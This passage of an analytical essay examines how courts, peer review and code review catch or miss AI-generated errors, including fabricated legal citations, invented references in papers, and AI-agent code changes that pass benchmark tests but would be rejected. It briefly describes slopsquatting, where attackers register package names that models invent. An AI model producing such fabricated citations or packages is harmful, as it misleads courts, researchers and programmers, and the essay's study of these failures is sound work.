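An opponent may also share the mistaken premise. American judges generally "rely on the parties to frame the issues for decision", a principle for which Bush cites Supreme Court decisions. Judges must raise some questions themselves, such as whether they have the power to hear the case, and a clerk may notice others. But if a tenant and a landlord argue about whether a repair was reasonable, and neither mentions that the lease put the whole duty on the landlord, the court may never consider that term.

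Opponents routinely contest slanted framing, but judges rarely record it as a fault because they expect each side to present its case favourably. Court records therefore provide no count of slanted briefs comparable to Charlotin's. Extreme cases can lead to sanctions. Bush lists disregarding or mischaracterising clear adverse authority among the kinds of misconduct that can make an appeal frivolous.

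English judges condemned AI-assisted framing in a 2026 case that Bot Mutiny describes. A police officer investigating a serious assault gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked it to write her personal statement to the court. In the prompt, the officer asked for the highest possible sentence and a text that would make a judge "weep when reading". The Court of Appeal said that no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way, but it rejected the offender's attempt to challenge his four-year sentence.

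The prompt made the officer's aim plain. Without it, the judges would have seen an emotional statement from a victim's family, and such statements are usually emotional. An opposing lawyer could have argued that the statement was exaggerated, but would have struggled to show that a model had been told to exaggerate it.

### When nobody objects

The defence lawyers in *Landberg*, the appeal over a fall on a sidewalk, never raised the fictitious cases in the other side's brief. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, lawyers on both sides cited fake cases. The city's lawyers cited four across two documents, and the lawyers for Tom Withers, who was suing the city over unpaid fees, cited two in reply to one of those documents. The judge discovered the problem when the court could not find the cases. All four lawyers said the judge's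 order was how they first learned that their own filings contained fake cases, so the other side had not told them.

On each side, one lawyer used AI to prepare the filings and a local lawyer signed them without reviewing them, so the second signature added no check. Withers's local lawyer later reviewed all of that side's filings and found further misrepresentations of law and a fake quotation. The judge cancelled the trial.

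In June 2026 the judge removed all four lawyers from the case and barred the two who had used AI from appearing in the district for two years, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. Law360's *All Attys In Miss. Suit DQd For Back-To-Back-To-Back AI Flubs* reported fines of $1,000 for each local lawyer and $2,500 and $3,500 for the drafters. By then another court had sanctioned one of the drafters for AI-invented citations in documents filed in March, two months after the *Withers* hearing.

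Fake citations have also ended up in judges' own rulings. Many American trial judges ask a party's lawyer to draft an order, which the judge can then edit and sign. In *Payne v. State*, Land (2026) describes an example involving Hannah Payne, who is serving life in prison plus 13 years for murder and other crimes. When Payne asked for a new trial, a Georgia prosecutor filed a brief citing non-existent cases and real ones that did not support the argument, and also drafted the order denying her request. The trial judge adopted much of the draft, including fabricated citations (Virginia Lawyers Weekly, 2026).

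The fake citations came to light at oral argument in the Georgia Supreme Court in March 2026. The prosecutor then admitted to using AI for both the order and the state's briefs, according to the ABA Journal's *Prosecutor suspended by state supreme court for artificial intelligence use*. The justices suspended the prosecutor from practising before them for six months. They also sent the case back for a new order and barred either party's lawyers from writing it, according to Court TV's *Payne appeal sent back to trial court as justices sanction prosecutor*. But a trial judge had already missed the fake citations, even though this was a murder case, where the stakes and the incentive to look for errors are very high.

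Georgia had a case of this kind before *Payne*. Belanger (2025) reported in *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* that the state's court of appeals had thrown out what appeared to be the first known ruling for a party that seemingly relied on fake AI citations. Charlotin's database also contains some hallucinations that judges introduced themselves. Elrod left these out when counting 239 American cases involving lawyers in February 2026.

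Appeals corrected both Georgia rulings, but the losing party needs time and money to appeal. Many cases lack an opponent who can do this kind of checking. The defendant may never respond to the lawsuit, or may not oppose a particular motion. A person without a lawyer may have to answer a professional brief without access to Westlaw or LexisNexis, where a single search can cost up to $100, according to Liu and colleagues. In Canada, a free public database covers judgments from all courts, and one tribunal has said that checking whether a case exists takes only a simple search of it.

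Free access would help people find fake citations, but it would help them much less in finding false premises. Someone who misunderstands the law may not recognise the same misunderstanding in an opponent's brief or know what to search for.

### When both sides and the court use similar models

Opposing lawyers and judges' clerks are useful partly because they approach a brief differently and make different mistakes. Suppose a brief omits an important decision, and the opposing lawyer and the clerk would each overlook it half the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will overlook it 25% of the time. If both rely on the same model and it always gives them the same result, both will overlook it 50% of the time. The real effect would depend on how often the models they use miss the same decisions and how much research people do without them.

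*Withers* is a warning about unverified work on both sides of a case. The court found the fake cases because it looked for the originals. One lawyer commented that two clients were in effect paying for ChatGPT "to argue against itself", according to 404 Media's *Judge Learns Lawyers on Both Sides of Case Used AI*. However, *Withers* doesn't show that models have the same gaps, because the two sides cited six different fake cases.

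Lawyers and clerks can check a citation even if they all use the same model, because they look it up in a database of real decisions. But if their models all omit the same relevant decision, there is no citation to look up. A mistaken premise is visible in the briefs, but if both sides' models and the clerk's model accept it, the judge will read three documents that agree. The judge may then treat the premise as settled and concentrate on the points still in dispute. Using a different model might help, but a clerk who researched the question before reading either brief would protect the judge better.

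## What does peer review catch, and what does it miss?

Peer review has no opposing counsel, and reviewers usually lose nothing by missing an error. Journals seldom publish their reasons for rejecting a manuscript, so science has no record of caught errors comparable to Charlotin's database of court decisions. Researchers have had more success measuring what reviewers miss, by auditing accepted papers or planting errors in manuscripts.

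### Fabricated references in published papers

The largest audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections. Three are preprint servers, where researchers can post papers before peer review: arXiv for physics, mathematics and computer science, bioRxiv for biology, and SSRN for social science and law. The fourth, PubMed Central, is an archive of peer-reviewed articles, mostly in medicine and biology.

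The researchers first searched for every title in two large academic indexes, which contained 95.1% of them. They used a language model to discard entries that weren't academic references and to repair titles that their software had misread, then looked for the remaining titles in Google Scholar. A title that still had no match might be invented, but it might also belong to an obscure conference paper. The share of unmatched references was fairly steady until late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and later rose sharply. The researchers therefore treated the earlier share as the normal level of error and counted only the excess. In simplified form:

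*fabricated references = unmatched references − (all references × normal unmatched share)*

If 1% of references normally have no match, about 100 in a new batch of 10,000 should have none. If 130 have none, the estimate is 30 fabricated references, but the method can't show which ones.

By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Assuming the trend continued until December, Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025. They consider this a lower bound because they counted only titles that don't exist. The estimate would be too high if something else had made real references harder to match after 2022, but arXiv subfields with stronger signs of AI-assisted writing tended to have higher rates.

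Other methods give much lower numbers. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, reports a count of 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. Articles in the PubMed Central sample have about 51 references each, so an excess of 0.27% implies nearly 1,400 per 10,000 papers. Differences in definition and method probably explain much of the gap. Both sources show a steep rise, but the total is far too uncertain to support a figure as precise as 146,932.

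Zhao and colleagues estimate that there were roughly 12,700 fabricated references in August 2025, of which about 8,100 (64%) were in PubMed Central, in articles that journals had already accepted. PubMed Central accounts for so many because it is very large. But its rate of fabricated references was also slightly higher than bioRxiv's, so these figures give no sign that fabricated references are less common in peer-reviewed biomedical articles than in biology preprints.

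### How many survive screening and review?

Moderators at arXiv, helped by software, screen papers before posting them. This screening is much lighter than peer review and was not designed to check references. Zhao and colleagues found that the rate of fabricated references was 4.5 times as high in 30,981 manuscripts the moderators had rejected as in accepted ones. The moderators apparently rejected careless papers for other reasons, which also kept out some fabricated references, but an estimated 78.8% of the fabricated references still got through.

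The researchers identified 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references and had journal versions in PubMed Central. They estimate that 85.3% of the fabricated references in the preprints remained in the published versions.

The 78.8% figure is for arXiv's moderation of papers mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science, while the 85.3% figure is for biology preprints on a different server. Multiplying them would therefore not give the share that gets through both stages.

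The 85.3% also only approximates the share that reviewers miss. If a reviewer noticed a fabricated reference and the journal rejected the paper, the catch would not appear in a sample of published papers. On the other hand, authors may have removed some of the missing 14.7% while shortening or rewriting a section, without anyone noticing that the references were fake. Even so, the result makes it hard to believe that journals routinely look up references.

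A journal's prestige makes only a limited difference to how many fabricated references it publishes. When Zhao and colleagues ranked the PubMed Central journals by scientific impact, the top tenth had markedly fewer fabricated references and the bottom tenth markedly more. Among the journals in between, the rate ranged from 0.11% to 0.24%, with no clear trend.

Most affected papers contain only a few fabricated references among many real ones, so spot-checks can easily miss them. Suppose one reference in a list of 50 is fabricated and each reviewer looks up five at random. A single reviewer has a 10% chance of finding it, and three reviewers working separately have a 27% chance. Looking up all 50 would almost always find it, but few unpaid reviewers would think it worth an afternoon.

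Authors seem to remove far more fabricated references than reviewers do, or to rely on models for few of their references. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 language models and found that between 14% and 95% of the citations they generated were hallucinated, compared with well under 1% of the references in most of the collections above. But in a survey for the same project, 41.5% of 97 researchers said they copied ready-made reference entries without checking them. Zhao and colleagues found higher rates of fabrication in papers by single authors and small teams. Similarly, many of Pfefferkorn's court cases involved small law practices. Co-authors may help by adding readers, though large teams also tend to differ from small ones in field and experience.

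Checking may become harder as fabricated references spread. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries that they could not trace to any real publication. A reviewer who searches for a fabricated title may find one of these entries and conclude that the work exists. Trying to open the work would expose the error, but that takes longer.

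### When conferences check every reference

In AI research, conferences are as important as journals. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-generated text, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the largest, and confirmed 100 fabricated citations in 51 of them. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, counts 53 papers with fabricated citations, about 1% of those accepted, and notes that three to five experts reviewed each one.

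The blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) quotes a statement from the NeurIPS board that the conference had instructed reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinations. Some reviewers may have flagged them in papers that the conference then rejected, so the audit can't give a detection rate. But it does show that telling reviewers to flag an error doesn't guarantee that they will look for it.

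*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) reports at least two likely fabrications in about 5% of papers from NeurIPS 2025 and about 5% from USENIX Security, a computer security conference. It counts only works that don't exist and references with substantially wrong author lists, not ordinary slips such as the wrong year. GPTZero found at least one fabrication in only about 1% of NeurIPS papers, but it published confirmed cases rather than likely ones.

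Other computing conferences have the same problem. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found fabricated references in nearly 300 papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found at least one fabricated reference in 2.3% of the papers at a 2026 conference on computing education. Most of the references that first looked suspicious in that study were to real works but had incorrect or unusual details, so an audit that relied on software alone would have wrongly accused many authors.

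Russinovich and colleagues used the software to scan one conference's papers for about $0.04 each. At that price, checking the 5,355 papers that ICLR, another large AI conference, accepted in 2026 would cost about $214, and checking all 19,525 valid submissions would cost about $781. People's time would cost more. If the software flagged 5% of submissions and three people each spent ten minutes on every flagged paper, they would spend about 490 hours in total.

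ICLR did run such a check in 2026:

1. Software extracted the references from each submission and searched for them in several bibliographic databases and on the web.
2. Area chairs examined the references that the software flagged.
3. The program chairs, who run the selection process, checked all the flagged references themselves, so at least three people examined each flagged paper.
4. The conference rejected every paper with a confirmed fabricated reference and gave the authors a way to appeal.

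The human checks were necessary because the software had what the chairs called a "significant false positive rate". For example, it flagged real papers when authors had translated a foreign title into English.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) checked for non-existent references after it had accepted papers for its 2026 conference. The ACL chairs say in a statement that software and then human experts found such references in over 100 accepted papers, and that the conference rejected all of those papers. The association's executive later decided that the authors would have to resubmit through the normal process.

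The ACL statement also says that peer reviewers had identified many non-existent references earlier in the process, and that the conference had rejected those papers too. The chairs don't say how many, so the reviewers' detection rate is unknown. The automated check found more than 100 papers that the reviewers had let through.

Later conferences have made such checks routine. EMNLP, another language-technology conference, announced in August 2026 that it had rejected 258 submissions with unverifiable references, according to Paperpal's *258篇论文因参考文献问题被拒*. Under the policy for EACL 2027, a European conference in the same field, GPTZero's software checks every reference and senior committee members verify any it flags. One unverifiable reference can get a paper rejected and bar all its authors from that conference for two editions.

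### Why conferences enforce this rule

The ICLR chairs said they acted on fabricated references because the problem was widespread and "relatively straightforward to detect". The conference's rules were much broader. ICLR had earlier said that authors must not make false or misleading claims or misrepresent results, whether or not they used AI, but that it would act only when a senior reviewer identified concrete evidence. A non-existent reference meets that standard more easily than an overstated conclusion.

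The chairs of a conference with nearly 20,000 submissions have good reasons to start with errors that are easy to prove. They have to treat authors consistently, and rejecting a paper can damage a young researcher's career.

The easiest errors to prove may not be the most damaging. The NeurIPS board said that incorrect references don't necessarily invalidate the rest of a paper. Misdescribing a real study can be much worse if the paper's main argument depends on it. Zhao and colleagues did not count misrepresented sources, but they believe these are more common than fabricated ones and harder to detect.

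As in court, a fabricated reference can be a sign of other faults, which fits the high rate of such references in manuscripts arXiv rejected. But Russinovich and colleagues have released their software publicly, so an author could use it to remove every fabricated reference in a few minutes without reading any of the real ones.

When a fabricated reference named real researchers, they tended to be prominent, with 68.8% more publications than researchers named in comparable real references. Zhao and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the genuine references in the same papers also leaned towards prominent researchers. Removing the fabrications might therefore leave some of this bias in place, and no reviewer could detect it from one paper.

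Conferences have also used automated detection to enforce rules about how authors write. In June 2026 the NeurIPS (2026) track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, announced that it would reject 178 submissions (18.4%) under its policy on AI use, relying on a model that detects AI-generated text. The organisers asked for evidence that people had contributed substantially to another 123 submissions. A detector like this can suggest that a model wrote an argument without showing whether the argument is sound.

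### How many errors of method do reviewers find?

Reviewers might reasonably neglect references if they spent the time on more serious faults. Del Mar and Hoffmann (2015), in *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, list referencing errors among minor flaws, along with clumsy writing. The major flaws they list include conclusions that the data don't support and a failure to cite important research, especially research that contradicts the paper.

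The best-known test of how well reviewers find serious faults is a seeded-error study, which plants known errors in a document and counts how many of them reviewers find. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, recruited 607 of the BMJ's reviewers. The BMJ is a leading medical journal. They inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors into each of three reports of randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets which treatment. They randomly assigned the reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught course or no training.

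Each reviewer found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 29% to 33%. *Keep calm and carry on* (Houghton, 2022) reports that they found about one in five of the minor errors. Training made only a slight difference. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, which pooled this trial with three others, found that training had no effect on the quality of reviews, although the results varied a lot.

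If three reviewers each independently find a given error 30% of the time, together they will find it 66% of the time. The real figure for an average error would be lower, because reviewers tend to notice the same ones. In the BMJ trial, the error reviewers reported most often in all three papers was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. They were particularly likely to miss errors about the study's context.

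Houghton points out that some reviewers recommended rejection before they had listed every error, and that some may not have known much about randomised trials. Stopping early is often sensible, and Del Mar and Hoffmann advise reviewers who find a fatal flaw to describe it and ignore the rest of the paper. But stopping early can't fully explain the low detection rate, because reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection had noticed the biased assignment, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

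One fatal flaw is enough for a reviewer to keep a bad paper out of a journal, even without finding all nine errors. Missed errors matter more when the journal asks for a revision, because the authors correct the faults the reviewers listed and the rest appear in an article that has passed peer review.

Experts can also miss many errors that take little judgement to find. An editorial summarised in the NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* mentions a study in which 260 readers missed 95% of 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report. If most of these were places where the report contradicted itself, the readers could have found them by comparing passages. The two studies used different documents and tasks, so they can't show which kind of error is easier to find. But neither supports the idea that expert readers reliably catch factual errors and fail only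 on matters of judgement.

### Do reviewers question the premise?

The BMJ trial tested whether reviewers noticed faults in how a study was done. But a well-run study can still start from a mistaken idea. For example, researchers might carefully test a drug for a condition that is really two different diseases. A small preliminary study published by the Peer Review Congress, a conference on research publishing, examined how reviewers and editors handled such mistakes.

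The study looked at the review histories of 12 research articles that the BMJ published in July 2021. It rated, from 1 to 5, how well the process could detect and manage two kinds of error. Review scored 4.5 for errors in the research itself but only 2 for errors in the "mental model", the underlying knowledge and beliefs that the research took for granted. A review history scored higher for mental-model errors if, for example, somebody had actively criticised the diagnostic categories used in the article.

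This is some of the most direct evidence that peer reviewers concentrate on methods and don't question premises, but it is weak. The ratings were judgements about the review process, and nobody had planted false premises to see whether reviewers would find them. The 4.5 for study errors also looks too high given the results of the earlier trial at the same journal. Because the sample contained only published articles, it left out any paper the BMJ had rejected for a bad premise.

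### How often do reviewers notice spin?

The evidence on slanted framing is much better, because medical researchers have studied it for years under the name of spin. Spin is reporting that makes a result look more favourable than the data show. Every sentence can be accurate, as when authors describe a treatment's benefits at length and barely mention its side effects, or emphasise the one outcome that improved out of several measured. The studies below cover work written before ChatGPT, so they can't show whether reviewers would handle an AI model's slant differently from a human author's.

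*Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies* (Lazarus, Haneef and colleagues, 2015) examined 128 published articles about medical treatments. Treatment in these studies was not assigned at random, so the patients who received it might have differed from the others in important ways. The researchers found spin in 84% of the abstracts, the short summaries that many doctors read instead of the full article. The most common kind was language implying that the treatment had caused the result, which appeared in 53% of the abstracts.

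In a 2016 follow-up, Lazarus and several colleagues examined how peer reviewers had handled spin in 128 reports of this type. Reviewers identified at least one example in 70 manuscripts (55%) and 123 examples in all, of which the authors completely deleted 82 (67%). But in 97 reports (76%), the reviewers missed spin in the abstract's conclusion.

Reviewers sometimes made matters worse. For 19 of the 128 articles (15%), they asked the authors to add spin, and the authors complied in 11 cases. *Impact of peer review on reports of randomised trials* (Hopewell, Collins and colleagues, 2014) reported a similar mixture. Reviewers persuaded authors to tone down their conclusions in 27 cases, but in 15 they asked for unplanned analyses, which give authors more chances to find a flattering result.

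Khan, Riley and colleagues (2022) misreport the 2016 findings in *The presence of spin in systematic reviews focused on diabetic neuropathy*, an article that recommends training reviewers to recognise spin. They write that reviewers failed to identify spin in nearly 80% of the studies, without mentioning that this figure applies only to the conclusions of abstracts. They also write that 15% of reviewers asked for spin in the conclusions of abstracts, when the original figure was 15% of articles and covered the whole manuscript. These mild misrepresentations got through peer review two months before the release of ChatGPT.

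### What happened when a funder asked for balance

The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), an American funder of health research, must review and publish a final report on every project it funds. Its reviewers usually include a patient representative, a specialist in the subject and an expert in research methods. An associate editor trained to identify problems such as spin combines their comments and can send the report back repeatedly. PCORI tells reviewers and editors to make sure authors present their results objectively and interpret them appropriately.

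In *Peer review reduces spin in PCORI research reports* (2021), Mayo-Wilson, Phillips and colleagues read the review comments on 64 reports. Reviewers or editors had identified spin in 55 (86%). They objected to biased reporting in 46, often because the authors had emphasised favourable results over the outcomes they had planned to measure. They objected to the interpretation in 40, for example because the authors claimed a benefit that their statistics did not support. Many reports had both problems.

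The authors addressed the comments about spin on 47 of the 55 reports. They changed the text of 38 and gave a reasonable scientific justification for leaving the other nine as they were. PCORI accepted the remaining eight even though the authors had not addressed all the comments.

| | 2016 study of journal review | PCORI study |
|---|---|---|
| Work under review | 128 journal manuscripts on non-randomised studies | 64 final reports, many on randomised trials |
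| Reports in which reviewers identified spin | 70 (55%) | 55 (86%) |
| Separate search for spin that reviewers missed | Yes, in the conclusions of abstracts | No |
| Authors' response | Completely deleted 82 of 123 examples (67%) | Changed 38 of 55 reports (69%) and justified nine |
| Could the editor reject the work? | Yes | No |

PCORI's 86% and the journals' 24% are not comparable. The 24% is an upper limit on a detection rate, because the researchers looked for spin themselves and knew what the reviewers had missed. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues read only the reviewers' comments, so they could not tell how much the reviewers had missed. If every PCORI report contained ten examples of spin and the reviewers noticed one in each, they would have identified spin in 100% of the reports while missing 90% of the examples.

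The fairer comparison is between 86% and 55%, the shares of reports in which reviewers identified at least one example of spin. Even this difference may have little to do with the reviewers' instructions. The main text of a PCORI report can run to 15,000 words, while a journal article may have a limit of about 3,000, so the report has more room for spin. If reviewers in both settings noticed any given example 30% of the time, they would find at least one in 51% of manuscripts with two examples each and in 88% of reports with six. Length alone could therefore produce a gap about as large as the observed one.

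The two studies differed in other ways too. PCORI's editors had training, the researchers studying PCORI counted editors' comments as well as reviewers', and the studies classified spin differently. Mayo-Wilson was also an associate editor at PCORI and rated some of the reports, although a second person rated every report.

The PCORI study is still evidence that reviewers can spot slanted framing. They objected to it in most of the reports they read, and the authors usually changed the text. In the 2016 study, authors also removed two-thirds of the examples of spin that journal reviewers identified. These results suggest that noticing spin is at least as hard as getting it corrected. To learn how much the instruction to look for spin helps, researchers would have to send the same manuscripts to reviewers who were given the instruction and reviewers who weren't.

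PCORI's comments also did little to remove spin from journal articles. Researchers usually publish their findings in journals too, and PCORI's comments about spin could have applied to 44 of the related articles. Of these, 27 contained the same spin, including 12 of the 19 accepted before PCORI sent its comments and 14 of the 24 accepted afterwards. Some authors removed spin from their PCORI reports but left it in the journal articles, which other doctors were more likely to read.

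## What does code review catch, and what does it miss?

Software teams can automate much more of their checking than courts or journals can. A computer can run a program in seconds and compare the result with what the programmer expected, but a legal brief can't be tested this way, and repeating a medical trial can take years. Tools can also check code against the exact rules of its programming language and look up the packages (ready-made components) it installs in public registries. However, automatic checks can't show whether a program does what its users need.

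### Five layers of checks

Suppose an AI coding agent, a model that can edit files and run commands, changes the program that calculates a city's bus fares. The change would usually go through five layers of checks:

1. The compiler translates the code into instructions for the computer. It rejects code that breaks the language's grammar, such as a line with a missing bracket.
2. The type checker, often part of the compiler, makes sure that each operation gets the right kind of data. It would reject a line that subtracted a passenger's name from a time.
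3. Tests run the program on chosen examples. If one ride should cost €2 and the program charges €4, a test of that case fails.
4. Automated scanners look for known problems, such as a password that a programmer left in a file.
5. A human reviewer reads the change and can object to anything, including a clumsy design or a fare that makes no sense.

Type checking is optional in some popular languages, including Python, so an error that a type checker would catch may go unnoticed until a test or a user runs the faulty line.

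Tests can have gaps too. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes two in SWE-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents try to fix real problems from open-source projects. Some of the benchmark's tests never run the code that the agent changed, and others accept a result that looks right without checking the deeper requirement.

Scanning tools address only about 16% of the issues that human reviewers identify, according to *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024). The blog post *What are code reviews really good for?* quotes a higher estimate from a study of seven open-source projects, which concluded that software could accurately detect 38% of the defects catalogued from reviews.

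### Which layer stops an invented package?

The closest counterpart to a fabricated citation is an invented package, where a model writes code that depends on a plausibly named package that doesn't exist. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five recent models almost 40,000 programming questions each and checked the packages they named against the main registries for Python and JavaScript. Invented packages made up 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions and appeared in 2.2% to 3.4% of answers.

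A similar test of models from 2023 and 2024 found average rates of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The open model in Churilov's sample has caught up with the others, but the best rate has not improved. Small models that programmers run on their own computers can be far worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), 39% of the packages one tiny model named did not exist.

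An attempt to install a non-existent package fails before the tests start. A coding agent that tries the installation will see the error and can correct the name. Churilov tested models that could not install packages, so invented packages probably reach human reviewers less often than these rates suggest.

More seriously, an attacker may register the invented name, a tactic known as slopsquatting. The installation then succeeds, and the attacker's code can run on the programmer's computer before anyone reviews the change. All five models invented 104 of the same names, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' models. Such registrations still seem rare, since only 25 of 2,282 invented names (about 1%) appeared in the registries within roughly six months, though at least one of those packages contained malware.

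Checking that a package exists won't always catch a hallucinated name, just as a Google Scholar entry doesn't prove that a paper exists. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the package names that small local models hallucinated already belonged to low-quality or lookalike packages in the Python registry.

Code also has a counterpart to the misrepresented source. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) describe a model that recommended a package called pywfm for reading files from an oscilloscope, an instrument that records electrical signals. The package is real but does something unrelated. It would install successfully, and the mistake would probably be noticed only when the program called a function that the package doesn't have.

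### What do human reviewers comment on?

In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) classified the defects found in nine industrial and 23 student code reviews. Excluding false alarms, 77% of the defects in the industrial reviews and 85% in the student reviews made the code harder to understand or change but did not affect what the software did. Examples include uninformative names and duplicated passages.

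In *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014) examined more than 1,400 code changes that programmers made during review, rather than reviewers' comments. About 75% of the changes concerned maintainability and 25% functionality, almost the same split as in earlier studies.

The figures from Microsoft are different. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 comments from review discussions in 2012 or earlier. Improvements such as more readable code were the largest category but made up only 29% of the comments, so most comments did not concern maintainability. The next largest category was questions and answers about understanding the change. Only 78 comments (14%) were about defects, although finding defects was the top reason developers gave for doing reviews. Of the defect comments, 65 pointed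 out small logical errors and six raised high-level problems.

None of these percentages is a detection rate, because the researchers did not count what the reviewers missed. The code that Mäntylä and Lassenius studied had also been through testing, which had probably removed many of the functional errors.

Code review could catch most defects even if most reviews miss some. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an estimate that reviews catch 60% of a product's defects, while *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, in which 54% of reviews failed to identify bugs in approved code. The first figure counts defects and the second counts reviews, so both could be true. For example, if a change contains two bugs and a reviewer has an independent 60% chance of catching each, the reviewer will miss at least one 64% of the time.

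These studies reveal little about whether code review catches wrong premises. Mäntylä and Lassenius excluded requirements and design defects from their classification. The six high-level comments at Microsoft, about 1% of the total, may be the closest thing to a count of comments on premises, but a high-level comment can also be about a poor design for the right goal.

### Do reviewers catch errors that tests miss?

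The clearest evidence that they do is METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers, the programmers who look after an open-source project and decide which changes to accept. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes, nearly all of which had passed SWE-bench's tests, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. METR did not tell them which changes were AI-written.

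The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR used that rate as the baseline. If they had accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score would have been 34 ÷ 68 = 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

The maintainers rejected some changes over style or the project's standards, and others because they judged that the change broke other code or failed to fix the original problem. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automated checks, and the agents could not respond to feedback, as a human programmer normally would. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better. METR paid the maintainers by the hour, with a bonus for reviews that their peers rated highly, which may have made them more careful than usual.

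Other researchers have estimated how many passing changes are wrong. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) cites an analysis in which 29.6% of passing changes behaved differently from the developers' own fix, but a different solution can also be correct. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one analysis in which 7.8% of passing changes were incorrect, and another, of an early GPT-4 system, in which 12.75% of all changes passed but were incorrect. These rates are much lower than the share that maintainers rejected, which suggests that many of the rejections concerned quality.

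### How often do people review AI-written changes?

A careful reviewer can help only with the changes a team sends for review. In a study that predates AI agents, Beller and colleagues examined more than 30 open-source projects that claimed to require review and found only two that reviewed every change.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, counted reviews of 33,596 pull requests that AI agents opened on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They found no recorded review for 61%, reviews by AI alone for 23%, and visible human participation in review for 16%.

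That comparison mixes very different projects. The right-hand columns below include only projects that had pull requests from both AI agents and people.

| | AI-written, all projects | AI-written, shared projects | Human-written, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| AI reviewers only | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| At least one human reviewer | 16% | 30% | 31% |

In the shared projects, people took part in reviewing almost the same share of AI-written and human-written changes. The low overall figure for AI-written changes therefore seems to largely reflect which projects agents work in. But 26% of people's comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, compared with 2% on human-written ones. The remaining comments included brief replies such as "thanks" as well as real criticism. On the other hand, a programmer who reads an agent's code before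 opening the pull request may leave no record of it.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) used a different sample and found that AI-written changes got less review than human-written ones, though the gap was narrowing. Among projects that merged some changes without review, 25% of AI-written bug fixes, 41% of AI-written code reorganisations and 69% of AI-written test changes were not reviewed, compared with 8% to 14% for the same kinds of human-written changes. A faulty test can leave a bug in the program undetected, but teams may consider tests low-risk because customers never use them.

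When people do review AI-written code, they may spend longer on it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code.

A pull request can be rejected without a reviewer finding an error. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) attributes only 35.7% of rejections to clear agent failures and found no visible reason for 33.1%. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites research that attributes most rejections to reviewers abandoning the request, duplicates of other work, and failing builds or tests, where automated checks had already found the problem.

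### What happens after AI-written changes are merged?

Teams sometimes have to fix errors that reviewers missed. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for pull requests that directly fixed a merged change within 30 days. They found one for 3.68% of AI-written changes and 2.34% of human-written ones. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for AI-written changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Agents and people may have worked on different kinds of tasks, so the gap doesn't prove that agents are more error-prone.

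These rates are low, but they include only errors that somebody noticed and fixed. In 69.6% of the fixes to AI-written changes, the agent that wrote the change also opened the fix. If it misunderstood the task the first time, it might make the same mistake again.

Studies of how long AI-written code lasts give conflicting results. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, analysed the same 854,139 lines in 88 ways. Code from agents under human supervision, mostly GitHub's Copilot, tended to last longer than human-written code. For Devin, a more autonomous agent, the result depended on the method, and comparisons within the same projects found no clear difference. Survival is also an ambiguous sign of quality, since a line may last because it is correct or because nobody has looked at it again.

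*Will It Survive?* (2026) cites a finding that teams revert (completely remove) Devin's changes more often, but *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) warns that a revert may reflect a redesign rather than a defect.

Reviewers and teams also let through problems that software can detect. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran a scanner on 1,210 merged AI-written bug fixes. Most of the new problems it found concerned maintainability; bugs were less common but often severe. As with fabricated references in journals, people may not use an available automatic check or act on its results.

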